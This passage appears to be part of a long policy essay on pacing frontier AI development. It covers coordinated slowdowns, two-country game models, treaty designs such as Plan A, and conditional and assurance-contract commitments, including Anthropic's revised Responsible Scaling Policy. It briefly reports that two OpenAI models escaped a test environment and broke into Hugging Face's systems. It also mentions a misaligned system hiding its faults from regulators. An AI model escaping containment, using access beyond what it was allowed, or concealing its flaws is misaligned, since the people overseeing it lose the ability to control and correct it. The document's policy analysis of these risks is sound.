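Suppose, with invented figures, that a company funds research into verification. There is a 60% chance that the research produces a usable method in time. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the US government proposes an agreement based on it. If the government does so, there is a 40% chance that the other countries that matter accept. The chance of getting the agreement is then

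0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%.

With the earlier figures of a 4% risk if the attempt succeeds and 15% if it fails, the overall risk would be about 13.7%.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, because the steps affect one another. For example, a foreign government may be far more willing to accept an agreement once it has seen that the checks work. Multiplying guesses made for each step in isolation would make the plan look less likely to succeed than it is.

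Procrastinate's problem arises at the last step, when the company itself has to slow down. The company can simply decide to start, so its present reluctance is not a constraint. But a 30% chance that it would back out when its turn came would lower the chance of success from 12% to 8.4%. The company could recover some of that loss by binding itself in advance.

### Having an option without using it

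People can also want an option without wanting to use it yet. Employees of rival AI companies took a similar position in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026. It came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They add that the world lacks the tools to pace frontier development deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these technical and governance tools, with a focus on automated AI research.

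More than 1,200 people had signed by the day after publication, and the count on the statement's website later reached 1,386. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and Anthropic had pointed to the need for such tools in June. Many senior staff signed, but most employees did not. On the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

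Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories don't ask any company to slow down now. They also don't specify what the tools would be, what should trigger a slowdown or who would decide. This let people with different views sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

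The statement clearly answers only the first of the four questions. The US government can fund research and open talks with other countries on its own authority. The steps are vague, with no deadline or estimate of success. Someone has to supply these details before anyone can judge whether the plan would work, though a short public statement could hardly include them all.

Signing was itself an option, since each employee could do it alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An employee who privately favours a slowdown may stay quiet if she thinks her counterparts elsewhere would oppose it, and she can learn from a public list of names if she is wrong. Schulman also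 wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

Some critics suspected the signatories of wanting regulations that favour their employers, or of exaggerating their products' power. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replied that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who signed was sincere. But the measures could do harm even if the signatories were sincere. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence and also signed, warned that the measures must be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse. A government that gained the means to slow AI development might use them too early, or against companies it disliked.

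### Whether the statement understates the danger

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the statement but thought it far too mild. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and answers his criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Soares objects to the opening sentence, which describes a dramatically better future as possible but "not guaranteed". He says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

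Soares also thinks the phrase "emerging risks" is ambiguous. Readers may take it to mean problems like the recent break-in, while many signatories mean the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. He doubts that security measures and oversight would achieve much once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He wishes the signatories had said that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control.

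Mowshowitz agrees that the opening is too soft and prefers Soares's wording about stopping. But he thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, and that the ambiguity was deliberate and wise. People who disagree about how bad the danger is can still agree to prepare. He thinks security and oversight are necessary but not sufficient, and that it will be easier to convince people of the second point once they have accepted the first.

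The dispute matters most for what governments build. A mild slowdown and a complete halt both require a way to check what developers are doing, so many of the same tools could support either. Where the tools overlap, Mowshowitz's approach loses little. But officials who think they are preparing for better cybersecurity may give the project a small budget and several years. If Soares is right about the danger, the project would then be underfunded and finish too late, partly because of the soft wording.

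### Building the capacity to regulate first

Three months earlier, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) had made a related proposal, that democratic governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while quickly building the ability to regulate it well. Winter and Bullock assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle it, and that its military uses will make some government oversight necessary. They also assume that governments need years to hire experts and set up secure ways of testing systems and sharing information, so officials who wait until the danger is obvious will have started too late.

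Winter and Bullock's proposal to keep options open is "radical" because of how much they would devote to it. They think governments should commit almost unlimited money and political effort, because the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth funding. They do worry about slowing innovation, so they favour measures that place little burden on companies.

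Their steps are much more specific than those in *Pacing the Frontier*. They want companies to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information privately to the government. Auditors would check both the policies and whether companies follow them, and the law would protect employees who warn officials about serious dangers. These demands can be light, and they estimate that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

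They also want rules that officials can update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its highly capable R1 system. A regulator could have changed the threshold quickly, but legislators would have needed to pass a new bill.

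Winter and Bullock disagree with many advocates of a slowdown about where this should lead. They think an international ban on frontier development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. But they argue that people who want a ban should support their measures too, since a better-informed government could carry out any policy more competently. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, also wants to begin with transparency at home, but he says transparency alone won't end an international race. A government might know exactly what its own companies were doing and still be unable to slow their foreign rivals.

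The proposal also relies on governments noticing in time that they need to act. If a misaligned system can hide its faults, as Kokotajlo fears, clear evidence may come only after it is too late to regulate. Even with clear evidence, a government may hesitate because acting would be expensive or unpopular. It would then resemble Procrastinate, able to do the right thing but certain not to. As a partial remedy, Winter and Bullock suggest passing rules that take effect automatically when a specified condition is met. Legislators would still have to choose a condition that a dangerous system could not conceal, and a later government could repeal the rules.

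## Coordinated slowdowns

In a coordinated slowdown, also called pacing, several developers or countries slow or pause AI development under shared terms. If only one of them slows down, the others remain free to continue.

### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

In a March 2026 essay on slowdowns, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, describes two ways a developer can hold back on its own. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead by working on safety until its rivals catch up, or it can drop out and let them pass. Neither needs anyone else's consent, which is a great advantage. But burning a lead gives the developer only as much time as the lead it had, and if it drops out, the developers still racing remain dangerous.

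*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare a pause by one country with a pause by two. Its model has a leading country and a follower six months behind, and covers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. The leader can stop for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. If the leader spends those months on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 29%. If both countries pause for the same 12 months, it falls only slightly further, to 27%.

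Countries that pause together can pause for longer. The risk is 7% after a 24-month joint pause and 2.3% after 36 months, whereas a leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead. These low figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop it. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%, because the follower does less safety research and eventually finishes its own project.

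### A game between two countries

Whether a joint slowdown can hold depends partly on what each country would want to do if the other complied. In Carlsmith's example, you lead one of two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes.

Carlsmith attaches no values to the outcomes, so suppose that a world you lead is worth 1, a world your rival leads is worth *v*, a shared world is worth halfway between the two, (1 + *v*)/2, and extinction is worth 0. If both countries race, each is equally likely to be first. With *v* = 0.5, your expected payoffs are:

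| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain yourself | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| You race | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 |

If your rival races, you do better to race too, because 0.35 is more than 0.2. But if your rival holds back, you do better to hold back too, because racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction for the sake of a world you like somewhat better.

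If your rival sees things the same way, there are two stable outcomes. Either both countries race or both restrain themselves, and in each case neither can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

Your best choice therefore depends on what you expect your rival to do. If *q* is the probability that it restrains itself, restraint pays when

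0.675*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) > 0.5*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above about 46%.

The answer changes if you think a world led by your rival would be as bad as extinction, so that *v* = 0. Joint restraint is then worth 0.45 to you, racing alone 0.5, joint racing 0.25 and restraint alone 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0.25 instead of the 0.45 they would get from joint restraint.

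The switch between the two games happens at a *v* of about 0.11, where 0.9(1 + *v*)/2 = 0.5. Restraint is still fragile just above that point. At *v* = 0.2, for example, you would need to be 84% confident that your rival would hold back. Anything that makes a rival's success less frightening, such as a believable promise to share the benefits, makes restraint easier.

The slowdown must also reduce the risk enough. With *v* = 0.5, joint restraint is unstable if it leaves the chance of extinction above one in three, because you would then prefer to race while your rival waited.

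Carlsmith notes that the real situation could be easier than a stag hunt. Two racing projects may be more dangerous than one, since either could fail. In that case, it may be better to hold back even if your rival races. With these values, holding back would be better only if the risk of extinction when both countries race were above about 73%, compared with 55% in the example.

Coordination could also be harder if a government sees no risk of extinction, because it would race whatever its rival did. It would value a joint slowdown and a joint race equally, at (1 + *v*)/2, so even a small loss from delay would make it refuse a deal. Assurances about its rival's behaviour would not change its mind, although evidence about the danger might.

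Carlsmith advises against assuming that the other side will race, because that assumption leads both sides to race. Gan is less hopeful about the incentives and assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by advancing in secret unless monitoring deters it.

### Three designs

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. The drafters estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

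The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

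The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in two years developers could do with 10²³ operations what now takes 10²⁴, and eventually people could train a dangerous system on home computers.

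The treaty has no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could first impose sanctions and, if nothing else worked, use sabotage or military strikes.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes the American and Chinese governments postponing superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that AI development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

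*Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains that existing companies would keep training AI in data centres that both countries can audit. A shared ceiling would limit how capable their systems could be, and the two governments would raise it together. Everyone in the world could use the resulting systems. Other countries would follow the same rules in return for a share of the wealth.

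According to Gan, the two countries in the scenario reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI systems match top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, these systems do much of the alignment work inside secure, closely monitored facilities.

AI development under the plan would be slower than in a race, but still fast. *Introducing Plan A* projects that the economy would grow by more than 100% in some years. A country that grew faster than its rival could soon overpower it, so the governments would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them could monitor.

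One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan complains that it gives the two governments no procedure for settling disputes before they start destroying each other's most valuable investments. A deal that lasts ten years will produce many disagreements about whether a particular system is safe. Scher and colleagues' draft includes a procedure that gives a country five days to answer a complaint and lets a council order inspections.

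Both of these designs need an agreement with China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the United States could start with its own companies and expand the arrangement later. They work at the AI Futures Project too, and they call these ideas tentative, after less than a week of work. They offer four options:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
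- Compute floors, under which a company must use, for example, at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves 5% for making its AI more capable.
- A research lag, under which companies may use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- A risk ceiling, under which outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates and the government caps it, perhaps at a 1% existential risk per month.

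*Creating New Options When Every Path for AI Development Looks Too Dangerous* proposes starting with the simplest option and moving towards the risk ceiling, with either the floors or the lag as the step between. In its view, the government could impose some form of pacing today with little preparation. A risk ceiling would need much more preparation because it depends on competent, honest assessors.

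A ceiling of 1% a month is also less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed just below it would pass a 5% limit in the sixth month and reach about 11% after a year.

| | Scher and colleagues' treaty | *Plan A* | Domestic pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who slows down | The US, China and as many others as possible | The US and China, then other countries | American companies |
| What they stop | Large training runs and research that improves general AI | Training above a shared capability ceiling | Depends on the option, from all improvement to excessive risk |
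| For how long | No end date, possibly decades | About a decade | Until an international deal replaces it |
| When they restart | After years of success in alignment research, expert agreement and strong controls on misuse | When people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned | When better rules are ready or, under a risk ceiling, when a company can show that it is safe to go on |

As part of *Plan A*'s restart, the governments would also give AI systems they trusted the final say over a few matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons, before anyone builds superintelligence. People would keep control of ordinary policy. According to *Introducing Plan A*, this would protect the world from human mistakes and coups, so superintelligence could wait until 2100 if necessary. But a mistaken judgement about alignment in 2040 might be impossible to reverse.

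### How long to wait, and when to restart

Supporters of slowdowns disagree about how long one can last. *Introducing Plan A* warns that waiting too long is dangerous because treaties collapse. Two successive treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its part in the second in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026. A country could also use hidden chips to build a dangerous system in a little over a decade. The paper therefore argues that the two countries in a slowdown deal should get what they need from it within a decade or two.

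Carlsmith has a similar concern about algorithmic progress. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, but automated research could speed it up. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing disaster for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

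Scher and colleagues start from almost the same rate of progress but draw a different conclusion. They think alignment may take decades to solve, so they would ban the research that makes a long pause unsafe. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research. Carlsmith replies, in effect, that nobody could be sure such a ban was working without a frightening amount of surveillance, especially inside a rival country. He also expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research, so even a short slowdown could achieve a lot.

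The conditions for restarting have received much less thought. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them stated conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

Each obvious condition for ending a slowdown has problems. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Governments could wait for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits might cause one. An accident-free period under the limits would also be weak evidence about the more powerful systems built afterward. A council of experts could assess the danger directly, but governments may not let it decide for them.

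Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the governments couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre took. Finke chose a short period because a country outside the agreement might suddenly catch up.

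Under Finke's agreement, the limits lapse unless governments agree to keep them, while under Scher and colleagues' treaty they continue until governments agree to lift them. Lifting them would require consensus on the treaty's council, whose first members would be the American and Chinese governments, so either could block a restart. Finke's agreement would probably be easier to join, but a country that wanted to race again could wait five years for the limits to lapse. The treaty protects better against restarting too early, but its limits might last longer than the danger.

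Carlsmith points out that permission to continue is easier to arrange within one country. An American company can show a regulator confidential evidence that its next system is safe, and the regulator can keep that evidence secret. An international body would employ people from rival countries, so the United States would expect anything it showed them to reach China. More convincing evidence might also be more useful to a secret Chinese project. Countries could share their methods freely, which the leader would strongly oppose, or they could agree only to stop and decide later how to restart. Perhaps AI systems could check the evidence without passing it on, but nobody has yet shown that this would satisfy two hostile governments.

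Carlsmith prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability over one long pause. *5 plan a scenarios* describes a treaty of this kind. Evaluators would work inside every laboratory that could build highly capable AI. If a system crossed a red line, the developer would have to stop training until it had fixed the problem, and the lines would rise as safety methods improved. One advantage is that evaluators would measure capability directly instead of guessing it from the amount of computation. But they can only test a system that already exists, and Scher and colleagues think developers need to stop before they train a dangerous one. Setting the red lines well below the dangerous level would help, but nobody knows where that level is.

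### Whether slowing American companies also slows China

Lifland and colleagues argue that domestic pacing would slow China too, in response to critics who say it would let China win. Chinese companies train their systems on the outputs of American models, and they may steal American algorithms. If American models were less capable, Chinese companies would gain less from doing either.

Gan's model includes this effect, since the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Even so, two of the four domestic options make the world more dangerous. The table shows the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe when the leader adopts a rule and the follower keeps racing.

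| Rule in the leading country | If the first country to finish ends the danger from both | If each country stays dangerous until its own project finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with all computing power serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Compute floors, with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Research lag | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

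The risk ceiling and the research lag make the leader's AI safer. Without a follower, they would cut the risk from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. But they slow the leader mainly towards the end, when AI systems are most capable and most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, and the world has two very dangerous projects instead of one. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period and also support a lot of safety research.

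The pause does little good in this version because nobody uses the time to make AI safer. If the leader used its research computing power for safety work instead of for serving customers, the risk would fall to 29% in the middle column. So a government that chose the simplest option might want to modify that option.

The rise in risk disappears in the right-hand column, where a race is almost certain to end in catastrophe anyway. The results also assume that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the model's results aren't independent evidence that China depends so heavily on American progress.

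Even if Lifland and colleagues are right that pacing would slow China, it might slow the United States more. This matters most for the risk ceiling, which they consider the best option in principle but which does worst in Gan's model. An assessor who looks only at the danger from one American company would miss the danger from a Chinese company catching up with it. A better ceiling would count both dangers, although that would give companies an excuse to go faster whenever a rival came close.

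Better security would also help. In Gan's model, if the follower learns from the leader half as fast, the leader can pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and a pause of that length lowers the risk from 29% to 18%. But better security would weaken the effect that Lifland and colleagues rely on, because a follower that learns little from the leader doesn't slow down much when the leader does.

### Harms that a slowdown could do

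Carlsmith supports efforts to make slowdowns possible, but he worries most that they would concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can stop a dangerous project without owning any AI, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them. Countries have no neutral authority that they all trust, so governments might merge their AI projects into one, or a single country might become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Whoever controlled that project or country would have enormous power.

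The rules might also affect ordinary life more over time. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that under *Plan A*, if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments might have to set up a cap-and-trade system for consumer chips or have manufacturers redesign them so that nobody could use them to train AI.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of the measures they propose, such as tracking researchers, but argue that a race is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Carlsmith adds that governments could divide oversight among several independent bodies, publish more of what they do, and set expiry dates for their powers.

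The comparison with a race is fair, but it doesn't answer the worry about concentrated power for every design. A treaty that leaves many companies in business under common limits concentrates power less than a single world project does. The safeguards also conflict with other aims. For example, an expiry date limits abuse, but rivals will also know when the race will resume.

A second worry is that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A slowdown in the United States alone could erase that lead, and an international slowdown could give China time to catch up or access to American methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their treaty.

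In principle, a slowdown could hold every country at its current level of AI capability. A seven-month lead might also matter little if nobody can control what the winner builds. Carlsmith accepts both points but thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss the problem. Someone might manage to control superintelligence, which would make permanent authoritarian rule a real possibility.

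In the two-country game, this is a disagreement about *v*. A democratic government that expects life to be tolerable in a world led by China has a reason to slow down if China does. One that expects permanent tyranny may want to race even if it accepts all the estimates of extinction risk. It might still prefer a slowdown that preserved its lead, an option the example leaves out by assuming that restraint leads to an evenly shared world.

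A slowdown could also end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. While developers wait, factories keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better algorithms. If the restraint collapsed, developers could use the added chips and algorithms all at once. Carlsmith mentions the risk that AI would then advance faster than society could adapt.

Gan's assumptions give an idea of the size of the jump. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a two-year pause, there would be 16 times as much computing power, so research would go four times as fast. Progress that would have taken 18 months without a pause would then take about six and a half months.

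In the model, a joint pause still greatly reduces the risk, because people learn so much about safety in the meantime. But the model can't really be used to answer this objection, because the danger of training a stronger system depends on how much stronger it is, and not on how quickly the improvement comes. A world that had six months to adapt instead of 18 might cope much worse.

The better reply is to design the slowdown so that fewer unused advances in chips and algorithms build up. Scher and colleagues would ban research into better algorithms and more efficient chips. *Plan A* would raise its ceiling in steps, and Finke also imagines small increases. Gradual increases work well if governments end the slowdown deliberately. If a war or an election ends it overnight, only the limits on chips and algorithms will have made the jump in AI capabilities smaller.

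A clumsy slowdown might turn people against AI safety without making anyone safer, and a military strike to enforce a treaty could start a war between great powers. Any slowdown also delays the benefits of advanced AI.

### A joint slowdown for the careful developer

In the running example, the careful developer had three paths and a 5% limit on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a joint slowdown would leave a 6% chance, because a rival might cheat, alignment might remain unsolved, or the restart might go badly. Like the other figures, this one is invented.

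| Path | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Everyone races | 20% |
| The careful developer stays in and spends its lead on safety | 15% |
| The careful developer stops alone | 21% |
| All developers slow down together | 6% |

The slowdown is by far the safest path, but its 6% risk of catastrophe is still over the 5% limit. With a good outcome worth 100 units and a catastrophe −1,000, its expected value is 0.94 × 100 − 0.06 × 1,000 = 34. All the other paths have negative expected values, so someone who maximises expected value would choose the slowdown unless the harm from the delay outweighed the extra safety. Someone who held strictly to the limit would need another measure that cut the risk by at least one more percentage point.

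The careful developer also can't choose this path by itself. If an attempt to arrange the slowdown has the same one-in-five chance of success as before, the overall risk would be 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 15% = 13.2%. To lower that risk further, the developer needs a way to make its rivals more likely to join that doesn't require it to stop alone first.

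## Conditional commitments to slow down

A conditional commitment is a promise to act if a stated condition holds. For example, a developer can offer to slow down if its rivals do too, so that it doesn't fall behind by slowing down alone. AI companies have also promised to add safeguards or stop if one of their own models becomes capable of something dangerous.

### Promises that depend on what a model can do

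The best-known promise tied to capability is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It rested on "if-then" commitments: if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company had to protect it better against misuse and theft (Anthropic, 2026). If the safeguards weren't ready, work had to stop. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

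A company can commit to slowing down under certain conditions without any rival's consent. Such a commitment can help a company that might otherwise fail to act when the time came, like Professor Procrastinate in the philosophical thought experiment. If the company publicly names the trigger in advance, its staff can prepare the safeguards and outsiders can complain if it ignores the trigger.

Anthropic says the policy partly worked. It pushed the company to build filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

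The triggers worked less well, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show it was high. More powerful models were available by the time laboratory trials ended. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but a company will struggle to persuade others to act if it is unsure whether its own model is dangerous.

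Promises about capability also leave rivals free to continue. The careful developer in the running example would find its promise hardest to defend once it reached its trigger and couldn't make its model safe, because it would then have to stop alone, which is the most dangerous of its original paths.

### Anthropic's change of policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer includes a general promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

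Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its other reasons included the unclear triggers and a political climate hostile to regulation. Some of the safeguards it might eventually need were also more than any one company could achieve alone. For example, a RAND report found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

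Executives were blunter, with one telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens but couldn't steer towards them when he changed his mind. A company that drops a commitment because the temptation to break it has grown loses the main benefit of having made it, although it may be right that the commitment was a mistake.

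Version 3.0 does contain narrower promises that depend on competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it would delay its own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
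| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it has caught up with them |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

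The promise in the top row is to use up a lead by delaying. The one in the middle row applies only if every close competitor is careful. If Anthropic is level with several rivals and one of them is reckless, none of the three promises requires it to delay. Anthropic describes this situation as likely when it explains why it changed the policy. It had issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May.

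Other developers have written the reverse condition into their frameworks. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and kept its own protections stronger. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under clauses like these, one careless company can lead several others to lower their standards.

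### The gap in "I will if you will"

Suppose two developers each say, "I will pause if you pause." They both keep their word if both pause, but also if neither does, because then neither condition is met. Each can therefore wait for the other to start, and they can race to superintelligence without breaking their commitments.

An assurance contract closes this gap by making each promise depend on what the others have signed instead of on what they have already done. Once enough parties have signed, all of them must act at the same time, and until then none of them has to. Many crowdfunding sites work like this, charging backers only if pledges reach a target. Some American states have also agreed to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the states in the agreement control a majority of electors, so no state has to go first.

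AI developers might disagree about how many of them are enough for a pause. Each could state the smallest number of developers, including itself, that would have to pause for it to join. Someone they all trust would then find the largest group in which everyone's condition holds, and that group would pause. Its size is the largest *k* for which at least *k* developers named a number no higher than *k*.

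To find the group by hand, start with everyone who is willing to pause on some terms. Remove anyone who asked for more developers than are left, count again, and repeat until nobody else has to leave. With five developers, this gives:

| Numbers stated | Working | Who pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 | Five are willing, and nobody asked for more than five | All five |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 and a refuser | Four are willing, so the developer that asked for five leaves. That leaves three, so the one that asked for four leaves, then the one that asked for three, then the one that asked for two | Nobody |
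| 2, 3, 3, 4 and a refuser | Four are willing, and nobody asked for more than four | Four |

In the top row, all five promises would also be kept if nobody paused. The rule removes this ambiguity by always choosing the larger group. In the middle row, one developer's refusal keeps the other four from pausing, although they all wanted to pause on some terms. In the bottom row, one developer still refuses, but the other four ask for slightly less, so they pause.

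Lower numbers make free-riding easier, though. In the top row, any developer that withdrew would end the pause for everyone, so none of them can race while the others wait. In the bottom row, the developer that asked for four might be tempted to refuse and take the lead, because the other three would still pause. A developer that names a high number protects itself against this but makes it easier for one refuser to prevent a pause.

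The rule also treats every developer equally. Four companies might reasonably pause if the refuser were two years behind them, but not if it were ahead. A more realistic contract would name particular companies, or require signatures from developers that own a given share of the world's AI chips. It would also have to define a pause, since a company that stops training new models but keeps improving old ones could claim to have complied.

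In the two-country stag hunt described earlier, holding back made sense only if you were at least about 46% sure that your rival would too. Here too, an assurance contract removes the need to guess, because it binds you only if you both sign. If your rival signs, you both hold back and you get 0.675. If it doesn't, you both race and you get 0.35, as you would have without the offer.

The contract would even help in the prisoner's dilemma. You would still like to race while your rival held back, but your rival now holds back only if you do. The only possible outcomes are then joint restraint, worth 0.45 to you, and a joint race, worth 0.25. All this assumes that the contract binds. If either country could sign and then race in secret, the original dilemma would return.

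For the careful developer, an offer of this kind is much safer than stopping first. If nobody accepts, it stays in the race at a 15% risk of catastrophe instead of the 21% that follows from stopping alone. If the offer raised the chance of a joint slowdown from one in five to two in five, the overall risk would fall from 13.2% to

0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 15% = 11.4%.

### What the companies have offered

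Anthropic's most direct offer to slow down came on 4 June 2026, in an essay about AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). If there were systems for checking compliance, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

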